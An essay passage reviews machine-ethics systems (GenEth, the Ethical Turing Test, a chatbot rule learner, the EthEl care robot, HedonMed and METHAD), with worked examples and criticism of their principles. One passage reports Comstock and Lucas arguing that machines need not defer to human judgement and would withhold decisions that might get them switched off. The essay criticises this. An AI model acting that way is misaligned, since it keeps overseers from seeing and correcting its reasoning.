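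In the next case, the drug would clear up debilitating symptoms, and the system should notify. But notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, the same as in the comfort case, where the verdict was the opposite. The ethicist can remove this contradiction by changing a verdict, adding a feature or widening a scale. Because the two cases differ in how much good the drug would do, the ethicist widens the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2 and scores the new case at +2.

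In the last case, the drug again offers only slight comfort, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The system should notify. The scores again match those of the comfort case, and a finer scale would not help because the amount of benefit is the same, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction with the patient, and a duty to maximise it.

GenEth thus assumes that if two cases have different correct verdicts, their descriptions must also differ. Anderson and Anderson think this is also useful when ethicists disagree, because the program can help show whether they see different features in the case, disagree about the degree to which a feature is present, or weigh the features differently.

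This improves on the 2006 procedure because an ethicist can now withdraw a verdict instead of always changing the principle. But the program cannot tell which repair is right. An ethicist can preserve a mistaken verdict by finding a distinction between the two cases, which is rarely hard because almost any two cases differ in some way.

Because its list of features can grow, GenEth can also partly handle Dancy's example of the torturer. A duty to maximise pleasure would count in the torturer's favour, but an ethicist could add another feature, such as enjoyment of another person's suffering, with a duty to minimise it. That would give the right verdict, though a committed particularist would expect to have to keep adding such features indefinitely.

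### A principle from six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson explain the learning algorithm with a car that can take over from its driver. The driver may be speeding, failing to stay in lane or about to hit something, and the car can either take control or leave the driver in control. Six cases produce five duties, which are to maximise prevention of collisions, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to people. The table gives the duty differentials in favour of the better action.

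| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane: the driver avoids an object by moving into an empty lane | leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifting: the driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital: the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
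| Hay bale: the driver, alone, brakes for a bale with another vehicle close behind | take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Speeding: the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian: the driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth begins with the clear-lane case, for which the ethicist has entered only the first three duties. In the order collision, lane, autonomy, the differentials are (0, 0, +2). Swapping the actions gives the negative example (0, 0, −2). All the scores so far lie between −1 and +1, so no differential can be lower than −2. GenEth starts with a single clause whose minimums are (−2, −2, −2). Every pair of actions meets these minimums, including the negative example, so GenEth must raise them until the clause excludes it. The two examples differ only on autonomy,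 and raising that minimum to −1 is enough. The learned rule is that one action is preferable to another if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

The drifting case adds a positive example, (0, +2, −2), and a negative one, (0, −2, +2). GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and now has two negative examples to exclude. Raising the lane minimum to −1 excludes the new one, and raising the autonomy minimum to −1 excludes the old one. But the clause (−2, −1, −1) has also lost a positive example, since the drifting case has an autonomy differential of −2. The program therefore adds a second clause, again starting at (−2, −2, −2). This one has to keep (0, +2, −2) and exclude both negatives. At a lane minimum of −1 or 0, the old negative (0, 0, −2) still gets in, because its lane differential is 0. At 1 it does not. The rule after two cases is:

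- lane differential at least −1 and autonomy differential at least −1, *or*
- lane differential at least 1.

The hospital case brings in speed and harm as new duties but leaves the rule as it was, because the rule already gives the right verdict. The hay bale widens the scales for collision and harm and forces a third clause. After all six cases there are five clauses:

| Clause | Minimum differentials | Cases covered |
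|---|---|---|
| Lane | lane 1 | drifting |
| Collision | collision 1 | hay bale |
| Harm | harm 1 | hospital, hay bale, pedestrian |
| Speed | speed 1, harm −1 | speeding |
| Autonomy | lane −1, autonomy −1, speed −1, harm −1 | clear lane |

In words, the car should keep its lane, avoid collisions and protect people from harm, and it should stop a driver from speeding unless speeding may be saving someone. Otherwise it should not interfere with the driver. This is a sensible summary of six verdicts, and Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine it.

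They repeat their argument against fixed weights and say that ILP also suits ethics because it works with very few examples, and experts agree on few ethical cases. A support vector machine, a statistical method that separates two classes of data, can also express more than fixed weights, but its models give almost no insight into the reasons for a decision. A decision tree built from the same driving cases covered fewer untested cases and was harder to read. With GenEth, one can trace a decision to a clause and the clause to the cases behind it, so one could justify a car's decision to leave a speeding driver alone by citing the hospital case.

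As in MedEthEx, though, much depends on the scoring. The ethicist scored the danger to a pedestrian in the car's path at 1 and the danger to a driver whom another vehicle may hit from behind at 2, which is hard to defend. These scores don't change the result here, but only because the harm clause requires a lead of just one point.

### Whether the principle can rank actions

MedEthEx chose between two actions, but a robot usually has more, and the Andersons want it to sort them all. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a "transitive binary relation" that divides actions into groups ranked by ethical preference, with all the actions in a group equally good. Transitive means that if one action is preferable to a second, and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. A year later, in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson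 (2015) added that the machine may choose any action in the top group.

The driving principle fails this test, for example, with three actions that differ only in their scores on lane keeping: −1 for Drift, 0 for Wobble and +1 for Hold. Drift is one point behind Wobble, a deficit the autonomy clause allows, so Drift is preferable to Wobble. For the same reason, Wobble is preferable to Hold. But Drift is two points behind Hold, which no clause allows, so Drift is not preferable to Hold.

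Because of this failure, a machine that sorts its options by comparing neighbours and swapping those that are out of order can choose the worst one. For example, if the list starts as Drift, Wobble, Hold, the machine finds each neighbouring pair in order, makes no swaps, and carries out Drift.

"Preferable" could be read more generously as "at least as good as". The autonomy clause supports this reading, since it makes every action preferable to itself. Drift and Wobble are each preferable to the other, as are Wobble and Hold, so the actions in each pair would be equally good. Drift should then equal Hold, but Hold is better, so the actions still don't fall into ranked groups of equals.

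A more serious problem arises when two duties conflict. Suppose Stay keeps the car in its lane but causes a collision, scoring +1 on lane keeping and −1 on preventing collisions, while Swerve scores −1 and +1. Each action is two points ahead on one duty, so the lane clause makes Stay preferable to Swerve and the collision clause makes Swerve preferable to Stay. None of the six training cases puts these two duties in conflict. Even in the clear-lane case, where one might expect the conflict, the two actions have the same lane score and the same collision score.

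*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the principle as dividing a space into regions, with one dimension for each duty. A comparison between two actions is a point in that space, and each clause marks out a region that begins at its minimums and extends upwards without limit. Swapping the actions moves the point to the opposite side of the origin. The principle contradicts itself whenever a point and its opposite both lie in some region. The autonomy clause's region contains the origin and everything within one unit of it, so when two actions are nearly alike, each is preferable to the other. The algorithm stopped raising the clause's minimums at −1 because the negative examples it had to exclude had deficits of two or more units, and no case had shown what to do about a deficit of one.

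*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) keeps the same form of principle but treats neither action as preferable when clauses contradict each other, with one favouring the first action and another the second. This rule works in one respect when applied to the driving principle, since the preferences that remain are transitive, as one can check from the five clauses.

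The drawback of the new rule is that few preferences remain. A lead of one point on lane keeping, collision or harm satisfies a clause by itself, so one action can be preferable only if it is no worse than the other on all three duties. Suppose the car can leave its lane to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Leaving the lane is better on harm and staying is better on lane keeping, so neither is preferable, and the principle gives no guidance on one of the easiest questions a car could face.

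The new rule does not guarantee an ordering for other principles either. Liao and colleagues give a ten-clause principle for a robot that looks after an elderly person. Two of its duties are to do the patient good and to maintain its own readiness, for example by charging its battery. In the situation that they work through, the robot's six possible actions fall into a single clear order. But the scales also permit these three actions, which are equal on every other duty:

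| Action | Good to patient | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +2 |

Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does more good, is at most three points behind on readiness, and is no worse on anything else. A is one point ahead of B on good and two behind on readiness, so A is preferable to B. B differs from C by the same amounts, so B is preferable to C. Under another clause, an action is preferable if it is at least three points ahead on readiness and at most two behind on good. C is four points ahead of A on readiness and two behind on good, so C is preferable to A. No clause supports the reverse of any of these three preferences, so the rule about contradictions does not apply. The preferences form a circle, so there is no best action.

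More cases could repair some of these faults. Suppose ethicists judge that Hold is better than Wobble. The reversed case becomes a negative example, and GenEth has to tighten the autonomy clause to exclude it, after which Drift is no longer preferable to Wobble. If they judge that Swerve is better than Stay, GenEth has to tighten both the lane clause and the autonomy clause, because the autonomy clause sets no minimum for collision and so also makes Stay preferable. Requiring a collision differential of at least −1 in both clauses would be enough to settle conflicts in which two points are at stake on each side. With one point on each side, each action would still be preferable to the other, so someone would have to enter that case too.

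The circle is harder to remove. The principle considers only differentials, and these are the same for A against B as for B against C, so it must treat the two comparisons alike. If it is right to give up two points of readiness for one point of good, then in a transitive ordering it must also be right to give up four for two. An ethicist might accept the smaller sacrifice and reject the larger one, because a robot with a flat battery is no use to anyone. Adding more cases can't make those verdicts transitive. The ethicist would have to add a feature that separates the two steps, perhaps the risk of running out of power. Weighted sums don't have this problem, since doubling a positive sum leaves it positive. ILP can learn principles that aren't weighted sums, but these can produce circles when a machine must rank more than two actions.

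The method is still useful despite these problems. Because the scales are short and the clauses are explicit, a program could search for circles and contradictions and present each one to the ethicist as a new dilemma. GenEth looks for contradictions between cases with identical scores, but this check misses circles, which only appear when one compares three actions.

### The Ethical Turing Test

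In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers, which avoids having to define intelligence. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to ethics in their Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicists' answers, though Anderson and Anderson did not specify the number.

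The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, a patient's refusal of treatment (the dilemma from MedEthEx), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and GenEth's principles matched 123 of their 140 answers (88%).

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so together they agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

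Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on each question, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions, and at least three did on the other 11. Those 11 questions had 17 disagreements in total and at most two each, so six had two dissenters and five had one. On the six with two dissenters, the project's own ethicist sided with the system and the four outside ethicists split evenly. The system therefore had a majority of the outside ethicists on 22 questions.

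On these questions, the outside ethicists agreed with GenEth more often than with one another, assuming that each question offered two answers, as each dilemma has two actions. They agreed with the system 85% of the time, while any two of them gave the same answer about 77% of the time on average. That is a respectable result for principles learned from so few cases.

It is less clear how much of this is due to learning. Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the training cases. GenEth reproduces the verdicts on those cases by construction, so the answers to these 17 show whether other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program, a useful check that MedEthEx lacked. Only the 11 new questions test whether the principles extend to other cases, and the Andersons give no separate percentage for them. They call the project ethicist's full agreement on the new cases "reassuring", but that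 ethicist scored the cases and shaped the principles, and so is not an independent judge of them.

One of the new driving questions was about a driver *mildly* over the speed limit. If the ethicist scores mild speeding at 1, taking control is two points ahead on speed and two behind on autonomy. Under the speed clause, the car should then take over, and no clause supports leaving the driver alone. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, so either most of them would want the car to take control from someone slightly over the limit or the project scored the case differently.

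Refusal of treatment was the most contested of the four areas, which is awkward because the Andersons had begun with that dilemma on the grounds that its ethics is clear. They reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was stronger in the three areas better suited to autonomous systems. This is a fair point about where to use machines, and it fits their view that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. The result also suggests that agreement within one project is a poor guide to agreement in the profession.

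The Andersons expect a higher score if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. This would help if some ethicists had misread a question. But it would also make the test easier than real situations, where the ethical features aren't pointed out. Part of the disagreement may come from ethicists who noticed something in a case that the project's scores left out, and clearer wording would hide that disagreement.

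Hooker and Kim's objection to relying on ethicists' intuitions also applies to the test. They also point out that the Andersons hope for breakthroughs in dilemmas that ethicists have been unable to resolve. The test could not identify such a breakthrough, since it would mark a machine wrong for correcting a mistake common among ethicists. Questions about pairs of actions also can't reveal the circles described above, which need at least three actions.

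### Rules with exceptions for a chatbot

GenEth's principles compare actions, but other researchers have used ILP to learn when an action is wrong in itself. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, wanted a customer-service chatbot to follow its company's code of ethics. Such codes require honesty or empathy but rarely specify what that means in a particular case, such as when a customer asks about a diet product. Their system starts with a few general rules, such as that giving a customer incorrect information is unethical, and learns more specific ones from examples.

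They combine ILP with answer set programming, a way of writing rules that hold by default. A rule can state that a conclusion follows if certain things are true and others "can be safely assumed to be false". If one of those assumptions turns out to be wrong, the conclusion no longer follows. This suits ethical rules, most of which have exceptions.

A human trainer enters requests and answers and marks each answer as unethical or acceptable. In an example from Dyoub and colleagues, the chatbot first recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer marks this as unethical. From this one case, the program forms the overly general rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then enters an acceptable answer backed by evidence, and the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. In the third case, which the trainer marks as unethical,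 the chatbot tells a customer that she will become fat without the product, playing on her emotions and spreading a false belief. A fourth answer plays on emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program now has two rules: an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence, or if it spreads a false belief.

Like GenEth, the program starts with an overly broad rule and narrows it when given a counterexample. People also supply the features and verdicts, and the rules can be no better than these. Dyoub and colleagues write that deliberately arousing fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. But because the trainer accepted the fourth answer, no rule that fits the examples can forbid every answer that plays on emotions.

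The chatbot's rules avoid GenEth's problems with ordering because they don't rank anything. An answer either breaks a rule or doesn't. This is enough for a filter that blocks bad answers, but it would not help a chatbot choose when every available answer breaks some rule, which is the kind of conflict the Andersons set out to resolve.

The evidence for this system is much thinner than for GenEth. Dyoub and colleagues ran the learning program on a small set of made-up examples, called the experiment preliminary, and left a trial in real conversations for later. A follow-up, *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), leaves the judging to a separate program that monitors the conversation. That program applies the written code where the code is clear and learns a new rule when it has none for a case.

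## A care robot that acts on a learned principle

MedEthEx advises a health care worker, who is free to ignore it. The Andersons' next system, EthEl (from "ethical elder care"), acts on its own decisions. It reminds a patient to take medication, and if the patient refuses, it either accepts the refusal or alerts an overseer, typically a doctor. The Andersons gave EthEl the principle that MedEthEx had learned because they saw the two dilemmas as analogous. Both involve the same three duties, and alerting the overseer takes the place of trying again to change the patient's mind.

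### When to remind and when to call for help

The Andersons then programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they call Nao the first robot, to their knowledge, to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. Nao can find the patient and walk over, bring the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer. Its designers write the finished principle into its program, so it doesn't learn while it works.

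The overseer first tells the robot:

- when the patient should take the medication
- the greatest harm that could follow from not taking it (for example none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the greatest good the medication could do
- how many hours it would take for that good to be lost

The robot uses these to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates the three duties, and the scores change over time. Reminding the patient gains points for preventing harm and doing good, while not reminding them loses points. The robot reminds the patient once its principle ranks doing so above not doing so. It alerts the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit, and until then it accepts the refusal. Reminding too often or alerting too soon would violate the patient's autonomy.

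Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a version of the principle, learned with GenEth, for the choice between alerting and not alerting. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. One action is preferable to the other if its differential is

- at least 1 on harm, *or*
- at least 3 on benefit, *or*
- at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy.

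Suppose a patient should take a tablet at noon. The robot reminds him and he says he will take it later. After four hours without the tablet, he would suffer harm scored at 1 and lose a benefit scored at 1. Alerting the overseer scores −1 on autonomy and not alerting scores +1. The Andersons say only that the scores depend on the amount of harm or good and the number of hours, so these figures are illustrative and assume that the harm and lost benefit rise steadily. The table gives the differentials in favour of alerting.

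| Time | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | −2 | do not alert |
| 1:00 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | do not alert |
| 2:00 | +1 | +1 | −2 | both |
| 3:00 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −2 | alert |
| 4:00 | +2 | +2 | −2 | alert |

At one o'clock the third clause favours not alerting. After two o'clock only the harm clause applies, and the robot sends its e-mail. If the tablet made him only slightly more comfortable and skipping it did him no harm, the benefit differential would never exceed 2 and the robot would keep accepting his refusal. If it relieved serious symptoms (a benefit of 2), the robot would alert the overseer at three o'clock.

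Nobody chose two o'clock as the time for the alert, though. In the reminder cases that the ethicist worked through with GenEth, the harm differential was either 0 or 2. The program set the minimum at 1, but any value above 0 and up to 2 would have fitted the cases equally well. A minimum of 0.1 would bring the alert forward to 12:12, and a minimum of 2 would delay it until four o'clock, when the harm has already occurred. The choice of minimum made no difference while scores were whole numbers, but once they change gradually, it determines when a doctor hears about the patient. An ethicist could settle the minimum with further cases, or the doctor could enter a shorter time to be safe.

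The three clauses match three of the four in the MedEthEx principle but omit the antibiotic clause, which made a fully autonomous refusal decisive even when the patient's life was at stake. A patient who refuses medication because of long-standing religious beliefs would therefore cause an alert once enough harm was at stake. *Robot Be Good* likewise states the principle without the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous.

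This is defensible, because an alert passes the decision to a person, who can still accept the refusal, and a robot is badly placed to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx left that judgement to its user. But an alert also reveals the refusal to someone else, which a second attempt at persuasion does not, so the two dilemmas are less alike than the Andersons assumed.

### Putting every action on one list

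A robot that lives among patients has to do more than choose between two actions. In 2015, Anderson and Anderson set out a general scheme called "case-supported principle-based behavior". Whenever the robot has to choose, it works out how each ethically significant action currently scores on every duty, ranks the actions by the learned principle, and picks one from the top group. It then carries out that action through ordinary steps, such as walking across the room, which it does not score.

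The list includes actions that hardly seem to involve ethics. On the Andersons' view, even the choice to stay fully awake has an ethical side, because it uses energy and shortens a machine's life. They imagine EthEl spending a day in a care home. It charges its battery in a corner until doing good outweighs maintaining itself. It then goes round asking residents whether they need anything, and breaks off to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. Later it reminds a man to take a drug that would make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and puts it off. EthEl accepts this and fetches a book for someone who can't reach it. When EthEl reminds the man again, he will soon be in much pain without the drug. He ignores the reminder, so EthEl explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it tells a nurse. Then, with its battery running low, it returns to its corner.

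The Andersons think it is important that the principle selects the best action instead of only ruling out unacceptable ones. A robot that followed only prohibitions might harm nobody but never fetch the nurse.

Charging is on the list because the robot has a duty to maintain itself. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says this duty does not give the machine moral standing. The robot has to keep running to fulfil its duties to the patient. Charging may come first when nothing else is pressing, but not when the patient would suffer great harm in the meantime.

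With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, the Andersons developed a fuller version on Nao. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten things the robot can perceive, including a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refusal, and persistent immobility. These determine the scores of six actions on seven duties. In one situation, all six actions score 0 on minimising harm, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility. Their scores on the other four duties are:

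| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind. Reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, but charging scores two points higher on readiness and seeking a task scores two points higher on good to the patient. Adding up each row would leave charging, reminding and seeking a task tied at −1. The learned principle breaks the tie by giving the commitment priority over both advantages.

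The table also handles autonomy more carefully than the earlier version. A reminder does not reduce the autonomy score, a warning lowers it by one point and notifying the overseer lowers it by two. If a reminder lowered the score as much as notifying the overseer, the robot could never remind anyone about a drug of slight benefit under the three clauses above, which would defeat much of the purpose of a reminder system.

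But people still have to decide how the robot turns perceptions into scores. If each of the ten perceptions is either present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, though some can't occur, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. An ethicist can check every clause of the principle and still miss a mistake in the scoring.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the system running on a simulated and a real robot. No trial with patients appears to have followed. The demonstrations show that a robot can turn sensor readings into duty scores, sort its actions and carry out the result. They do not show that patients take their medication more reliably, tolerate the reminders, or receive alerts early enough to help. The day in the care home is fictional, as is another of the Andersons' examples, in which a robot gives the television remote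 to one resident because the other saw her favourite programme the day before. That decision would need a duty of fairness, but Nao's first version had only the three medical duties.

### What the robot has to notice

The ethicists who took the Ethical Turing Test read descriptions of their cases, but a robot has to gather the facts itself and may apply a sound principle to a situation it has misread.

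Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* illustrates how hard this could be. A home care robot may have to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard someone fall, recognise sarcasm, judge whether a person means to harm himself, or decide when to dispense medication that the patient has not asked for. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) regard "do no harm" as a basic principle for health care robots in *Designing robots that do no harm*, but see key challenges in creating robots that follow it.

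The Andersons' prototype avoids much of this because a doctor supplies the facts about harm and benefit, which is sensible for a single drug. But the robot still has to observe the patient's behaviour itself. A resident who doesn't answer a warning may be annoyed, asleep, hard of hearing or unconscious. If the robot registers only that he ignored the warning, it scores its actions the same way in all four cases. The scores also don't represent uncertainty separately. Jeremy, the Andersons' first program, multiplied each effect by its likelihood, but this robot treats its observations as certain unless its designers allow for error in the scores. The designers could make it alert someone whenever it was unsure, since a needless alert usually does less harm than a missed emergency. But frequent false alarms would intrude on patients and lead staff to ignore the robot.

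Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, who interviewed Anderson and colleagues, raise a different worry, that a robot with a finite set of principles might fail to recognise that a situation calls for ethical judgement at all. They call this a moral version of the frame problem, the old problem in artificial intelligence of how a machine can tell which facts matter to what it is doing.

Susan Leigh Anderson replies that the robot never has to recognise such situations. Whenever a machine deals with people, some of its possible actions are better than others, so the principle should govern all of them, "no matter how trivial". She thinks people who see a difficulty here picture ethical dilemmas as cases of serious harm. She also expects that, for the foreseeable future, machines will work in particular domains, where only a limited number of features matter.

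This settles when the robot should consult its principle, but the robot may still miss a relevant feature. Suppose a resident asks it to bring her a notebook from the table, but the notebook is another resident's diary. The robot scores the errand as good to the patient and finds no duty against it, because privacy is not among its seven duties. It makes the wrong choice even though it has treated the errand as an ethical one. An ethicist could add privacy with GenEth, but only after someone had thought of the problem. The Andersons hope that principles will guide robots in unanticipated situations. They may do so, but only when the situation is a new combination of familiar features.

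Michael Anderson's more modest answer is that every agent with finite capabilities, including humans, makes mistakes and can hope to learn from them. He also doubts that the list of relevant features is endless. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect robot, but it makes the lack of trials more serious, because designers would find the missing features through trials.

### One duty instead of several

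Comstock and Lucas, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, would remove the list of duties. They argue that human agents have one overriding duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", and that artificial agents have the same duties as human ones. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, which need not be the best. Welfare here means happiness, and a decision is good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy.

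Their imaginary machine, HedonMed, looks for actions that meet this standard and performs one of them. When it lacks the time or information to finish the search, it falls back on ordinary moral rules. The idea comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should reason as utilitarians under ideal conditions but follow well-tried rules in daily life, where they are usually hurried and ill-informed. HedonMed keeps calculating after it applies a rule, and replaces the rule's answer if it finds a better one. At first it would behave much like EthEl, since both start from expert judgements. Comstock and Lucas expect the two to diverge as HedonMed learns more about what makes people happy.

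HedonMed and EthEl would differ most over autonomy. HedonMed counts a patient's control over his life as part of his happiness, so on rare occasions it would override a fully autonomous refusal for the sake of his welfare. Comstock and Lucas say that EthEl would never do this. That is true of the principle EthEl took from MedEthEx, but it doesn't fit their own account of EthEl, in which it adds up its scores for harm, benefit and autonomy (listed here in that order). Early on, reminding the patient scores (0, 0, −1), a total of −1, and not reminding him scores (0, 0, +2), a total of 2, so EthEl doesn't remind him. Later, reminding him scores (+2, +2, −1), a total of 3, and EthEl does.

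The learned clauses can give a different answer from adding the scores. Suppose that not reminding now scores (−2, −2, +2). Reminding then has the higher total, 3 against −2. But not reminding is still three points ahead on autonomy, so the antibiotic clause makes it preferable, and no clause makes reminding preferable. Adding the scores is closer to HedonMed's way of deciding than to EthEl's.

A single measure of welfare does have advantages. Amounts of expected welfare can't form the circles that the care robot's ten-clause principle allows. HedonMed can also take into account people other than the patient, whom EthEl's three duties don't cover. In one of Comstock and Lucas's examples, Paul wants medication for a small, tolerable pain, while Peter will die without it. HedonMed gives it to Peter. Most people would agree with that decision, but it doesn't obviously meet the stated standard,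 because Paul has to bear a pain the medication would have relieved.

The disadvantages are larger. HedonMed needs all the necessary information about the patient's physical and psychological state, so perception is a much harder problem for it than for a robot that gets five facts from a doctor. Comstock and Lucas concede that the technology did not exist when they wrote, and they accept duties like Ross's as a starting point until it does. Their first premise also assumes utilitarianism, which the Andersons gave up because it can justify sacrificing one person for the benefit of others.

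Their treatment of human oversight is troubling too. They consider and reject an extra duty for machines to defer to human judgement, because human judgement is prone to prejudice. But they expect HedonMed to withhold any decision that people would find so inhumane that they would switch the machine off. This might prevent some terrible actions, but doctors could no longer tell from its recommendations what it had calculated to be best, and so could not correct the calculation.

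Michael Anderson allows, in the interview, that net good might be the only ethically relevant feature, but he would still want a finer set because it helps to show the reasoning behind a decision. A nurse can check little if a care robot reports only that sending an alert had the higher expected welfare. But if it reports that the patient is two hours late taking a drug and that going without it causes harm within four hours, she can look at the doctor's entry and see whether it is right.

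## METHAD: a clinical adviser that learns numerical weights

The Andersons' medical programs handle only two dilemmas, what to do when a patient refuses treatment and what to do when a patient doesn't take a tablet. Hospital staff bring many others to clinical ethics committees. For example, parents may want to stop a child's chemotherapy, a family may ask for treatment that can't help, or a patient may no longer be able to say what she wants. METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) is an attempt to cover this wider range with one program, which Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) present as a proof of concept in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. They point out that solutions to other dilemmas are often more controversial than in the Andersons' case of treatment refusal, where the law already gives competent patients the right to refuse.

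METHAD advises on whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. Like MedEthEx, it uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles and leaves out justice. But it learns numerical weights, which the Andersons had abandoned because they thought weights could not represent how duties relate.

### From twenty answers to one number

A doctor, ideally with the patient, answers up to twenty questions. The questions on benefit cover how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that is, what would happen without treatment, and whether the patient would rather live longer or live better. The questions on harm cover how much the treatment might shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how much risk the patient will accept.

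To assess autonomy, the doctor rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent. If it is impaired, the next source of the patient's wishes is an advance directive, which should count for more the better it fits the situation. A relative or other surrogate comes next, and their view should count for more the better they know the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, only benefit and harm should count.

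The answers feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted causal links. Omari and Mohammadian had already proposed such maps for artificial moral agents in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics* (2016). Each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's age or the principle of beneficence. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. A connection's weight is positive if more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and negative if it leads to less.

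At each step, a node multiplies the value of each node that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A common choice is S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns 0 into 0.5, a large positive sum into nearly 1 and a large negative sum into nearly 0. The network repeats this until the values stop changing. The final value of the output node is the recommendation, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

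In one case that Meier and colleagues trace, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The inputs are an enormous benefit, minimal risk, full capacity and a refusal. The output first rises sharply because of the medical benefit, then falls again as the refusal takes effect, and METHAD finally recommends that the doctors do not intervene.

A toy network with invented weights shows how such a spike can arise. It has two inputs, a large benefit and a competent refusal, each with the value 1. The benefit feeds the recommendation directly, with a weight of +4. The refusal feeds a node called "respect the refusal" with a weight of +4, and that node feeds the recommendation with a weight of −6.

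| Step | Respect the refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | S(4) = 0.98 | S(4 − 6 × 0) = 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | S(4 − 6 × 0.98) = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The benefit affects the recommendation one step before the refusal does. If the final weight were −4 instead of −6, the output would settle at 0.52 and the advice would be to treat.

The curve also makes the network more flexible than the fixed sums that the Andersons rejected. Suppose the refusal's input falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 as the patient's capacity drops from full to moderate, marginal and absent. The output then settles at 0.13, 0.17, 0.32 and 0.73. The first step raises the output by only 0.04, and the last raises it by 0.41. In a plain weighted sum, every step would have the same effect.

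METHAD's real weights come from a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, runs the training cases through each set, and picks the sets whose outputs come closest to the experts' verdicts. It combines these into a new generation, adds a few random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

### Sixty-nine cases from the literature

Meier and colleagues chose cases of the kind that come before ethics committees as their source of verdicts. They rejected court judgments because what is legal and what is ethical can differ, and public surveys because a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. They took the cases from seven published collections to avoid relying on the habits of their own hospital. The books often included a suggested solution. Where they didn't, the ethics team at the researchers' institute entered the decision that a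 committee would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues claim only that a program meant to reproduce committees' advice can learn from these verdicts, not that the verdicts are objectively right.

This gave 69 cases. Meier and colleagues split them in three different ways, each time using two thirds (46) for training and one third (23) for testing, and trained ten networks on each split. In the table, the error is the average distance between METHAD's output and the target verdict on the scale from 0 to 1. Agreement is the share of cases in which the two fall on the same side of 0.5.

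| Kind of case | Cases | Error, training | Error, test | Agreement, training | Agreement, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy, abortion | 8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives, consent in adults | 13 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 87% | 60% |
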